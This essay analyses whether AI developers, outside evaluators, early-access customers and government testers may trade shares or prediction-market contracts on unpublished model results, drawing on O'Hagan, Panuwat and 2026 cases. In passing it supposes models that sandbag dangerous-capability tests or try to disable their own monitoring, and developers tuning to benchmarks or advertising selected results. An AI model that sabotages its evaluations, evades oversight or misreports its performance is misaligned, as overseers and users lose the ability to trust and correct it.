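Suppose a developer's chief executive wants to bet against a rival before a product launch, and the board agrees. In *O'Hagan*, the Supreme Court accepted that a trader who has his source's permission deceives nobody and so does not violate section 10(b). Justice Thomas, dissenting on this part of the case, pointed out that a company could hand out trading rights "as a perk or bonus". Other investors would then be at the same disadvantage as if the trader had stolen the information.

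Justice Ginsburg answered that the statute is "only a partial antidote" to the problems it was meant to address. That is a fair reading of a law against deception, but she concedes most of Thomas's point, because the misappropriation theory protects investors only when the trader has also betrayed someone else.

Consent does not always make the trading lawful. Even with consent, a chief executive cannot trade his own company's shares on inside information, because he owes a duty to the shareholders he trades with. In the SEC's view, a company that authorizes such trading in a takeover bid may itself violate Rule 14e-3(a). A person who owes duties to two parties may also remain liable if he tells only one of them that he plans to trade. The Court's example was a lawyer who owes loyalty to both his firm and its client. Similarly, a developer could not permit an engineer to trade on secrets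 that a customer had entrusted to both of them.

An employee who tells his employer that he is going to trade avoids the federal fraud charge even if the employer objects, but the employer can sue in state court to stop him. Ayres and Bankman note that courts in some states would make an insider hand over his profits even if the company had lost nothing, while others require proof of harm. No court had yet applied either approach to trading in another company's shares.

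A board might agree to such trading because it costs the company little. Ayres and Bankman describe the right to trade other companies' shares as a form of pay that those companies' shareholders mostly fund. They found a few companies that had explicitly granted it. Developers have reasons to refuse, including their reputations and the likelihood of an SEC investigation, but they have little financial reason to protect the people on the other side of the trade.

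### A developer trading on its own plans

A developer could also trade for itself. Suppose it finishes a model that will do most of what a listed company's main product does, then bets against that company's shares before the launch. Ayres and Bankman conclude that this would generally be legal because the developer is the source of the information, and "you cannot deceive yourself". They cite Susan Woodward, a former chief economist of the SEC, who reported that eight securities lawyers had all told her a company may trade its rivals' shares, and that none had heard of a case against a company for doing so.

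Ayres and Bankman use the chipmaker Intel to estimate what such trades might earn. On November 10, 1998, Intel reported that demand for its processors was about 4% higher than expected. Shares in Compaq, a computer maker that bought Intel's chips, rose 4% the next day, adding more than $2 billion to Compaq's value. An Intel employee who had spent about $250,000 on options in related companies over the previous two weeks could have made roughly $53,500. The options markets were too small for Intel itself to make a profit that mattered to a company its size.

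This may be why Ayres and Bankman guessed that employees often made such trades on a small scale but companies did not make them on a large one. They admitted that their evidence was thin. An AI developer could also be more tempted than Intel was, because news that a model can replace a company's main product should affect that company's share price far more than slightly stronger demand for chips affected Compaq's.

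In 2016, MedSec, a small cybersecurity company, took flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, instead of reporting them privately to the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings. The shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's pay depended partly on the success of the bet. St. Jude sued for defamation, but the FDA later confirmed that hackers could exploit flaws in the equipment.

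MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no duty of confidence, so regulators had little basis for a case under the misappropriation theory. A developer whose model found a flaw in a listed company's software could make the same defense. Many people were troubled by the St. Jude case because patients learned of the flaws before anyone had fixed them. That objection is serious, but it would apply equally if Muddy Waters had published the findings without trading.

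The law is stricter when a company trades its own shares, in which case it counts as an insider and must disclose what it knows or abstain from trading. This matters even for a developer whose shares are not listed on an exchange, because such companies sometimes buy shares back from their staff. If the developer hid a major advance from the staff who were selling, it would be underpaying people to whom it owed a duty.

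Contracts can also restrict an AI developer. A company that receives another company's secrets in confidence, as lawyers and accountants do, can become a "temporary insider" that owes a duty to the other company's shareholders. If a software maker gave a developer unreleased code to test, the developer probably could not trade the software maker's shares based on what it found. It might still be able to trade shares of the software maker's competitors, unless the contract said otherwise.

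The comparison with officials is weakest when the information is about a developer's own models and plans. The misappropriation theory protects the source of the information, which in this case is the developer. The developer can therefore use the information itself or let its staff use it, although strangers bear the losses. Ayres and Bankman argue that this will lead to too much trading of this kind, because a company that permits it keeps the gains and bears few of the costs.

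The gap is partly specific to American law. British and EU rules against insider dealing do not require a breach of duty, so a source's consent is not a general defense. Under those rules, a developer would more likely have to argue that its plans were not inside information about the other company. That argument might fail if the developer planned to launch a product that competed directly with the other company's main product.

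### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators do not work for the developer, so their duty to it depends mainly on what they have promised. Under an SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, a duty exists "whenever a person agrees to maintain information in confidence". On that view, an evaluator who signs an ordinary confidentiality agreement may not secretly trade on the results.

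A federal judge in Texas took a narrower view in 2009, in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban. The SEC alleged that Cuban had agreed to keep quiet about an upcoming share offering by Mamma.com, an internet search company, and then sold his shares before the announcement. The judge held that a promise to keep a secret is different from a promise not to use it. Insider traders usually keep their secrets, since they would lose their advantage by telling others. Under the ruling, trading deceives the source only if the trader has also agreed not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case in 2010 without settling this point, and a jury later cleared Cuban.

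The judge's distinction is persuasive, and it shows a weakness in how evaluators usually think about confidentiality. In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures, METR describes sorting information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer has given METR access to a model and what the model can do. Even among themselves, they call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only they can see what it writes, and they work on a secret copy of METR's testing software.

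METR also has new staff practice answering questions about sensitive subjects, and it keeps a log of slips and near misses. Staff may criticize a developer's published safety plan, but they should avoid saying, for example, that no lab is close to being able to do some task, because that could reveal what METR has seen in unreleased models.

METR lists forecasting on public prediction markets, on topics where staff may have inside knowledge, as one of the easy ways to slip up. The same list includes calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays and admitting that METR does not have access to something, so METR is treating a forecast as a possible leak. A well-informed forecast can reveal a secret even if the forecaster stakes no money. But someone who quietly buys shares may reveal nothing, and METR does not mention a ban on such trades in its account. METR does limit how many people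 know each secret, which reduces the number who could trade on it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) deals more directly with money. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, and it refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organization must stay out of its evaluation.

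These rules are mainly meant to prevent biased findings. An evaluator who owns a developer's shares might be too lenient, and one whose fee depends on a good result almost certainly would be. Recusal has the useful side effect of keeping a developer's shareholders away from its unpublished results. However, it might not stop an evaluator without shares from buying some after seeing the results, or from investing in a rival.

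Developers would find Apollo's recusal rule hard to copy. Many of their own model testers are paid partly in company shares, so the rule would exclude most of them. Some employees argue that their friends and colleagues influence their judgment far more than their shares do. This may be true, but both influences are a concern.

Most obligations on evaluators protect the developer or the evaluator's own reputation. A promise of secrecy to a developer is different from a duty to the public and can conflict with it. If an evaluator finds that an unreleased model is dangerous, the public may want to know what the evaluator has promised to keep secret, and only the developer can release the evaluator from that promise.

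Some of Apollo's norms serve the public, such as its refusal to take work that would misrepresent its research, but Apollo adopted them voluntarily and could change them. As a nonprofit, METR has a somewhat firmer obligation, because state attorneys general can act against a charity whose managers use it for private gain. This is still a duty to pursue the charity's purpose, not a duty to each citizen not to trade.

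### Customers with early access

The organizations that received Mythos Preview before the public are in a similar position to the evaluators, but the case that they owe a duty is weaker. Ayres and Bankman suggest that Ford employees who help another company design and test a new machine for Ford's assembly line may become temporary insiders of that company. By the same reasoning, a bank that helped a developer test a new model might not be allowed to trade the developer's shares on what it learned. A customer that only received the model early, without promising confidentiality, would be more like an ordinary buyer.

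What a customer discovers by using the model is harder to classify. Suppose a bank uses Mythos Preview to examine a supplier's software, finds a serious flaw and sells its shares in the supplier. The bank made the discovery itself, though with Anthropic's tool, so it may be the source of its own information. If the supplier had shared its code in confidence, the bank would owe the supplier a duty. Otherwise, the best argument against the trade is that Anthropic offered the model only for cybersecurity work, which does not include choosing which shares to sell.

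That limit resembles what the judge in Cuban's case required, a promise not to use information. But the limit concerns the use of a model, and a court might decide that it does not cover everything a customer learns in the process. Anthropic could also waive the limit. The bank's own employees would still owe the bank a duty, just as the engineer owes one to Anthropic.

### Government testers

A tester at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may run the same experiments as one at METR, but the federal tester's duties come from the STOCK Act and from ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The STOCK Act covers executive-branch employees as well as members of Congress. The ethics rules restrict trading on "nonpublic Government information", which covers what an employee learns through her federal job, so it should include test results from a private company's model.

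Suppose a developer tells this tester that she may trade on her results. The developer can waive its own claim to secrecy, but it cannot release her from her duty to the government. Even if her supervisor also approved the trade, she would still owe a duty to citizens. Under *O'Hagan*, a trader who owes duties to two principals may still be liable if she discloses her plans to only one of them, and the tester has no practical way to disclose hers to every citizen. No court seems to have decided such a case, but the text of the STOCK Act strongly suggests that she would be liable, and only Congress could clearly change that.

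If a METR employee made the same trade with the consent of both METR and the developer, she would probably not violate the misappropriation rule. The model, the results and the investors on the other side of the trade would be the same, but she would not hold public office. The part of the officials' rule that no employer can waive therefore depends on the office, and applying it to private testers would require a separate justification.

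The British Civil Service Code forbids civil servants at the UK's AI Security Institute from using information from their official duties to further private interests. This is similar in principle to the STOCK Act, which does not apply to them.

### Whether developers owe the public a duty

One possible justification is that developers already owe the public something like an official's duty. Their decisions can affect the safety of people who have never used their products. They may also know things that only a government would otherwise know. For example, testing Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's staff the sort of knowledge that intelligence agencies guard closely.

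Private people sometimes have duties to the public. For example, the American code of ethics for professional engineers requires them to put public safety first, even when their employer disagrees. But this is mostly a duty of care, a duty not to endanger people, while the rules against officials' trading rest on a duty of loyalty, a duty not to use a position for oneself. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes must warn drivers, but it may also use the discovery to design a better car and outsell its rivals. Similarly, a developer's influence over public safety is a good reason to make it warn people about dangers, but a much weaker reason to stop it from profiting from what it knows.

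The developers' own founding documents come closer to a duty of loyalty. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

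However, these documents give the public few rights. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in its public purpose. Generally, only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2%, can sue to make directors balance the interests properly. Owners can also abandon the public purpose. For example, Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024.

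The best evidence for a public duty may be the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under those terms, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This seems to resemble an official's obligation, and public authorities can enforce it. But it governs only how directors make certain decisions, so it does not restrict what an engineer may buy or prevent OpenAI from using an unreleased model to get ahead of a competitor.

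Voluntary commitments add less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they set themselves. These commitments have some force, because a company that breaks a public promise may face a charge of deceiving consumers. But they concern dangerous models, and none forbids a company or its staff to profit from early knowledge.

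The case against a general public duty is stronger at present. A developer's employees hold no public office and take no oath to the public, and citizens cannot appoint or dismiss them. Directors also have duties to the owners who funded the research, and a rule against exploiting that research would remove much of the reason to invest.

Officials also get much of their information from people who are required to provide it. Clinical Data had to submit confidential documents to the FDA to sell its drug. It could reasonably expect the agency's chemists not to use those documents to enrich themselves, and it had no other regulator to choose if it didn't trust them. A developer that tests its own model has not forced anyone to hand over a secret. This difference would shrink if a developer held information that other companies or the government had no real choice but to give it.

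A duty to the whole public would also be hard to define. If a developer could never use unpublished knowledge for its own benefit, it could hardly plan a product, and if the public could consent to some uses, someone would have to consent on its behalf. Legislators can avoid this problem by specifying which people and uses a rule covers, as Congress did when it limited the duty in the STOCK Act to insider trading. They can forbid AI engineers to make certain trades without first showing that the engineers are public servants, but they need a reason that does not depend on public office, such as the harm to other investors.

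## When test results and release dates can be traded on

An AI insider can harm other investors only if there is an asset to trade whose price depends on the insider's information. An official who learns that the FDA will approve a drug can buy the manufacturer's shares. Test scores and launch dates are not themselves traded, but an insider could profit from knowing them by trading shares of a company that the news will help or hurt, or an event contract that pays out on the news itself.

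### The materiality test

Trading in shares on inside information is illegal only if the information is material, which is hard to judge when it concerns something that may never happen. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was in talks with Combustion Engineering. Some shareholders sold their shares before Basic announced the merger, and they later sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected this and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Even a fairly small chance of a merger can be material, because few events matter more to a small company's shareholders.

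The Court took this test from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company. The facts of that case are closer to an AI evaluation. In November 1963 the company drilled a test hole in Ontario and found unusually rich copper and zinc ore. A single hole could not show how large the deposit was. Employees who knew the result bought shares and options before the company announced a major discovery the following April. The appeals court held that the drilling result was material and treated the insiders' eagerness to buy as evidence that it was. An AI company's employees may similarly see one striking result from a partly trained model long before anyone knows what the finished product will do.

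An invented example shows how the test might apply to an unpublished evaluation result. A listed company sells transcription software. Its shares are worth $100 each if no AI developer releases a much better product this year, and $80 if one does. Investors think the chance of such a release is 10%, so the shares trade at $98. Then a developer's evaluation shows that its new model transcribes as accurately as a professional at a tiny fraction of the cost. An employee who sees the result raises her estimate to 40%, so she values the shares at $92. The information is worth $6 a share, which is the 30-percentage-point rise in probability multiplied by the $20 loss. A reasonable investor would want to know about a 6% difference.

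Most evaluation results would matter much less to investors. If a larger company would lose only 0.5% of its value when its transcription business failed, the same result would be worth 0.15% of its share price. A finding that a model sometimes does badly on purpose in tests of its dangerous abilities might raise the chance of a delayed release from 5% to 15%. If a delay would cost a listed cloud provider 2% of its value, the finding would be worth 0.2% of the provider's share price, less than the shares might move on an ordinary morning. The finding could be immaterial even if it were the most important thing the developer learned all year, because materiality depends on how much information matters to investors, not to the public.

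### The Mythos leak

In March 2026, investors learned about an unreleased model through an accidental leak. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic identified the model as Claude Mythos and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed it was testing a model with some early customers and called it "a step change" in performance.

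Fortune broke the story on the evening of Thursday, March 26. By 15:15 GMT on Friday, less than two hours after US markets opened, shares in four cybersecurity companies were down, CrowdStrike's by 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks' by 5.5%, Zscaler's by 5.6% and Tenable's by 8.3%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Bloomberg attributed the fall to the Fortune report, as PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* notes.

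The timing makes the leak a likely cause of the fall, but does not prove that it caused all of it. The figures come from partway through one trading day and do not separate the leak's effect from that of other news. Investors were already nervous. Cybersecurity shares had fallen in February after Anthropic released an earlier security tool, and an analyst quoted by the technology news site DIGIT called that fall part of a "panic‑driven, narrative‑led selloff". The bank Berenberg pointed out that the abilities under discussion in March were not new in principle. Another analyst thought the market was "misinterpreting the news", Maliarenko reported for the investment site Oninvest.

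The shares fell again in April, after Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview and its plan to give security companies early access. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports one-day falls of 11.4% for Zscaler and 7.5% for CrowdStrike, but notes that analysts had recently given Zscaler mixed assessments. By June, investors instead thought Mythos was increasing demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). Privette's *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026) found that 13 large listed cybersecurity companies had gained 64.4% for the year by November 2.

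An Anthropic employee who bet against these companies in early March could have made a quick profit by closing the bet the day after the leak, but would probably have lost heavily by holding it until November. He would have known what the model could do, but not whether investors would see it as a threat to security companies or a reason for customers to buy their products. This uncertainty makes evaluation results riskier to trade on than a takeover bid, which nearly always raises the target's share price. It doesn't make them immaterial, since investors plainly cared about the news even when they disagreed about what it meant.

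A stranger who found the draft in the data store and sold CrowdStrike shares that afternoon probably would not have broken any insider trading rule. The same trade would have been riskier for an Anthropic employee who had read the draft at work.

### Shadow trading

The employee's trade would be shadow trading, because she would be using Anthropic's secrets to trade another company's shares. The SEC's case against Matthew Panuwat, the Medivation executive who bought options on Incyte, was its first over shadow trading and is the main test of whether US law forbids it. The case also shows how a regulator can prove that one company's secret is material to another.

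Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) describes the evidence. On August 18, 2016, Medivation's chief executive emailed Panuwat and 12 colleagues to say that the buyer wanted to complete the deal that weekend, and named the price. Seven minutes later Panuwat began buying call options on Incyte, which would pay off if its shares rose. He spent $117,000, about half his annual salary, and his orders made up 70% or more of the day's trading in each option he bought. Medivation announced the deal four days later. Incyte's shares rose 7.7% that day, and he roughly doubled his money.

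Incyte had no part in the deal and was not Medivation's business partner. The SEC argued that few cancer drug companies of that size were left to buy, so a deal for one made the others more attractive. Medivation's bankers had listed Incyte as a comparable company, and Panuwat had received the list. An economist testified for the SEC that a merger announcement typically raises the share prices of other companies in the same industry.

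Panuwat replied that Incyte's shares had moved by at least 7.7% on more than 400 days. Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Case Heads to Trial* explains that the judge thought a jury could still treat the rise as evidence of a connection between the companies. One day's movement in a volatile share is weak evidence by itself, but the bankers' list and the seven-minute delay are harder to explain away. After the jury found Panuwat liable, the judge imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197, three times his gain as the SEC calculated it, but refused to ban him from running public companies.

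The appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) said the judges appeared divided. Akin Gump thought that even the comments most favorable to Panuwat pointed to a new trial at most. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept shadow trading as insider trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. Until it rules, the theory rests on one trial court's decisions.

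If the verdict stands, the SEC could use similar evidence against an Anthropic employee who sold cybersecurity shares in March 2026. The fall in February had already shown that Anthropic's announcements could move these shares, so she would have had good reason to expect another fall. A case about a company that nobody had yet connected with AI would be harder to make, because the SEC would have to show that a test result made a release more likely, that the release would take customers from the company, and that investors would notice.

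A group that supported Panuwat objected that shadow trading liability would stop employees from trading across whole industries whenever their own company had important news. The judge was not persuaded, but the objection is stronger for AI than for cancer drugs. News of a merger between two drug companies affects a few similar companies, while a new general-purpose model might affect companies that sell software, translation, legal research and customer service. Someone who knows what the next model can do may have material information about dozens of listed companies at any time. A rule that accounted for this would leave her little to buy except broad investment funds, though Federal Reserve officials already face similar limits.

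### Event contracts

Event contracts remove most of this uncertainty about how investors will react. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer can take either side, "Yes" or "No", and the two prices add up to about $1. If "Yes" costs $0.20, traders as a group think the event has roughly a 20% chance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* gives, as one example, a contract on whether a car company will release a certain type of car by the end of the year.

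An event contract might pay $1 if a developer ships a new model by Friday, with "Yes" priced at $0.20. An employee who knows that the model will ship buys 10,000 contracts for $2,000. When the model ships, she receives $10,000, a gain of $8,000. The people who bought "No" paid $0.80 for each of their 10,000 contracts, and they lose all $8,000. Ignoring fees, one side's gain on an event contract always equals the other side's loss.

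In practice, her purchases would push the price up, so she would make somewhat less. The launch could also be delayed. If she were only 90% sure of the date, her expected gain would still be $7,000 on the $2,000 she spent. Some of the people who lost money to her would have kept it if she had not bought, because their offers would have found no other buyer.

Event contracts also change what counts as material. In *Basic*, the Court weighed the probability of an event against the size of its effect on a company. An event contract has a fixed payout, so only the probability matters. Whether a model ships on Thursday or the following Tuesday would hardly affect any share price, but it determines whether a contract that expires on Friday pays out. Knowing the release date can therefore be worth 80 cents per dollar of payout to someone trading that contract.

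### Suspicious bets on OpenAI's products

OpenAI dismissed an employee over such bets in February 2026. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing WIRED, reports that an internal investigation found that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee. It reminded staff that they may not use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets".

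There may have been many more such bets. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked for suspicious trades on events connected to OpenAI, such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the cryptocurrency accounts that people use to trade on Polymarket. The most striking were 13 wallets with no earlier activity, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser. They were used to bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, an average of almost $24,000 per wallet.

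This is much weaker evidence than the dismissal. One trader can open several wallets, so the number of wallets can overstate the number of people, and a wallet does not show where its owner works. A search for unusual winning bets will also find some that were just lucky. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 wallets bet on OpenAI's products, 20 of them belong to insiders, and a screening method flags 90% of the insiders' wallets but only 0.5% of the others. It would flag 18 insiders' wallets and about 50 innocent ones, so roughly three in four of the flagged wallets would be innocent. When insiders are rare, even a fairly accurate method can flag mostly innocent wallets.

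The 13 new wallets are harder to explain by luck, because people don't usually put $24,000 into a new account without some reason for confidence. That reason might still have been a rumor, a hint in the company's advertising or a file somebody found online. The pattern justifies an investigation, but accusing anyone would require knowing how many new wallets bet on the wrong date and how many appear before launches at other companies.

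Other launches have raised similar suspicions. The Information reported that, in December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The sum is small, and anyone who follows the industry closely might have made the same bet without inside knowledge. An employer is much better placed than an outsider to tell whether a bettor had such knowledge, because it can check who knew the date and when they learned it.

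### The charges against a Google engineer

On May 27, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. It was their first prediction-market case against an employee of a listed company, and they had evidence from Google's internal records. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal tool to look up confidential data and then bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". The bets concerned Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of popular searches, not its AI models. Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. He faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

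Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* adds that Spagnuolo allegedly bet on one person to top the rankings, then switched to another after Google's internal data changed. If prosecutors can prove the switch, it would be much stronger evidence than a winning bet from a new wallet, because it would link particular trades to particular information. The tool carried a "Google Confidential" banner, and he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies.

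None of this has been tested at trial. On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to the WIRED story on which Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) is based. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The commodities charge relies on CFTC Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011 and modeled on Rule 10b-5, the SEC rule that courts apply to insider trading in shares. Rule 180.1 forbids intentional or reckless fraud in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities. It does not generally require traders to reveal what they know, so a grain company can still trade on its knowledge of its own harvest. But the misappropriation theory can apply to an employee who secretly trades on his employer's information. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider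 Trading Charge* (2026) explains that the CFTC's parallel civil complaint follows this reasoning. The agency treats the bets on search rankings as swaps and accuses Spagnuolo of betraying Google's confidence to make them.

Prosecutors can therefore charge a private employee without the Eddie Murphy rule, which they used against Van Dyke because he was a soldier. But a case under Rule 180.1 would probably fail if Google had knowingly let its engineers bet on the rankings. An Army commander could not make a soldier's bets lawful as easily, because the Eddie Murphy rule restricts federal employees directly.

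#### Are bets on AI releases swaps?

Rule 180.1 may not apply if the contracts are bets rather than swaps. A swap requires an economic consequence, which Sidley thinks may be harder to show for Google's search rankings than for Maduro's removal. In November 2026, a Manhattan federal judge ruled that sports contracts on another platform, Novig, were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). That ruling does not settle the status of other contracts, but it shows that courts will not accept every event contract as a swap.

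A contract on the release of an important AI model should be easier to defend as a swap than one on search rankings. When news of Mythos came out, the shares of several other companies fell by 5% or more, which is good evidence of an economic consequence. A contract on the release date of a minor update, or on what an executive will say at a launch event, would be harder to defend. The law might then protect people who lose bets to insiders on major releases but not on trivial ones.

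#### When a secret counts as property

Wire fraud is a possible alternative charge, which requires proof of a scheme to obtain money or property but not proof that the contract was a swap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a Wall Street Journal columnist and others who had traded on the contents of his columns before publication, holding that the newspaper's confidential business information was its property.

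A federal appeals court read this more narrowly in July 2025, in the case of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles. Chastain knew which collectibles the company would feature on its homepage and bought them beforehand. The court threw out his conviction because the trial judge had not properly instructed the jury on when confidential information counts as property. According to Sidley, the decision means that such information must have commercial value to the business. The prosecutors in the Google case seem to have prepared for this requirement, since they allege that a coordinated, secret launch of the search rankings brings users, press coverage and advertising revenue to Google.

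An AI developer could say much the same about the release date of a major model. The argument is less certain for evaluation results. A result showing that the new model beats its competitors clearly has commercial value, because the developer can use it to win customers. It is harder to say that a result showing the model behaves badly is valuable property. Keeping it secret may save the company from embarrassment, but that is not quite the same as commercial value. Commodities fraud therefore seems the better fit of the two charges for bets based on safety results, provided that the contracts are swaps.

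### How much information event contracts make tradable

Event contracts make it possible to trade on much more information about AI. Release dates are the clearest example, since they seldom affect a share price by much. Test scores can also become tradable if the public will eventually see them. Polymarket has offered contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month, and an employee who has seen her company's unreleased model beat the current leader would have an advantage in trading them.

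People can trade on some test results that never become public by betting on the release decisions those results affect. Suppose a contract on whether a model will be released this month costs $0.80 for "Yes" and $0.20 for "No", and the correct side pays $1. A tester then finds that the model tries to disable its own monitoring, and she estimates that the chance of release has fallen to 30%. Each "No" contract is now worth $0.70 to her, so she expects to make $0.50 on each one she buys. The contract can be settled even if the public never hears about the test, because the public will know whether the company released the model. Once she holds "No" contracts, she also has a financial reason to recommend a delay, while a colleague who holds "Yes" contracts has a financial reason to recommend a release.

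Insiders can trade on a secret only if someone offers a contract on a relevant subject, worded so that the platform can determine the result from public facts. A contract on whether a particular unreleased model had cheated on a particular test would itself reveal the secret. Other people must also be willing to bet. If they suspect that only insiders care about an obscure question, they will demand better odds or stay away, leaving insiders little to win. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made just over $13,000 together, a modest sum for people who may earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

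Platforms can limit insider trading further by refusing to list contracts whose outcomes a few employees can decide or know in advance. Some platforms have changed their attitude to insiders. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the incentive his site gives people "to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo. But its competitor Kalshi has banned traders for using inside information, and a leading platform planned to check some users' employers before letting them trade in riskier markets, according to Sidley. Such checks would catch careless employees more often than determined ones, who could ask a friend to place the bet.

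Most of the remaining information either never leads to a public event or is valuable because of what people can do with it. Examples include the details of a failed training method, the wording of a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and the experience engineers gain from months of work with an unreleased model. It is hard to buy a contract on any of these, but a competitor might pay a great deal to learn which training method failed, and an attacker might do the same for the wording of the request.

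## Using inside knowledge without trading

A developer can profit from an unpublished test result without buying shares or event contracts. It can use the result to change its product, schedule or sales pitch, which most people would consider ordinary business. At least six such uses are possible, some much easier to defend than others.

| Use | Who may lose | Can outsiders detect it? | Does society want it? |
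|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | Competitors | Rarely | Usually |
| Timing a release | Customers or competitors | They see the date but not the reason | Yes, if the reason is safety |
| Tuning to a benchmark | Competitors and anyone who relies on the score | Sometimes, with a hidden test | Rarely |
| Choosing which results to advertise | Customers | Only by repeating the tests | Not if the choice misleads people |
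| Winning customers | Competitors | Sometimes | Yes, if the claims are true |
| Lobbying | Competitors and the public | They may see the meeting but not the knowledge behind it | Only if officials get the full results |

If tests show that a model often gets drug doses wrong, the developer should use that knowledge to retrain it. Competitors may lose customers to the better product, but patients benefit. The timing of a launch is harder to judge. OpenAI delayed a launch over safety concerns in September 2026, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). But a developer that knew its next model was far better could also delay the launch while it sold one-year contracts for the old one.

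Advertising can mislead people even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of winning any benchmark. If one model's developer tests both on 20 benchmarks, its model will win about ten by luck, and the developer can publish only those results. It can also show the same selection to a large customer in a private meeting, or lobby legislators to require a safety test that it already knows its model passes.

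5 CFR 2635.703 forbids officials from improperly using nonpublic information to further a private interest. A developer could hardly operate under that wording, because nearly everything a company does furthers a private interest.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in a widely used web server program. It could warn the program's maintainers. It could also protect its own servers, sell early access to customers who want to check theirs, or delay the model's release until the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

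A duty not to use the finding would forbid all of these, including the warning. Publishing it instead would help attackers. Telling only the maintainers would be safer, but in securities law such a private message looks rather like a tip.

In 2026 Anthropic did some version of all four with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. The company says these projects support much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure, so the work protected both the public and Anthropic.

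The selfish and unselfish uses were mixed in other ways too. Anthropic held back a general release because it thought nobody had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Meanwhile, it launched Claude Security, a tool that helps business customers scan their code using its public models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free credits. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that some people suspected its caution was partly marketing.

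Confidentiality also made it harder to warn others. The partners had asked for it, and Anthropic had written it into their agreements. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), the company changed its position in May so that partners could tell others who might have similar flaws. The terms were sensible because a company would not want its own weaknesses publicized, but the same flaw can exist in many companies' systems.

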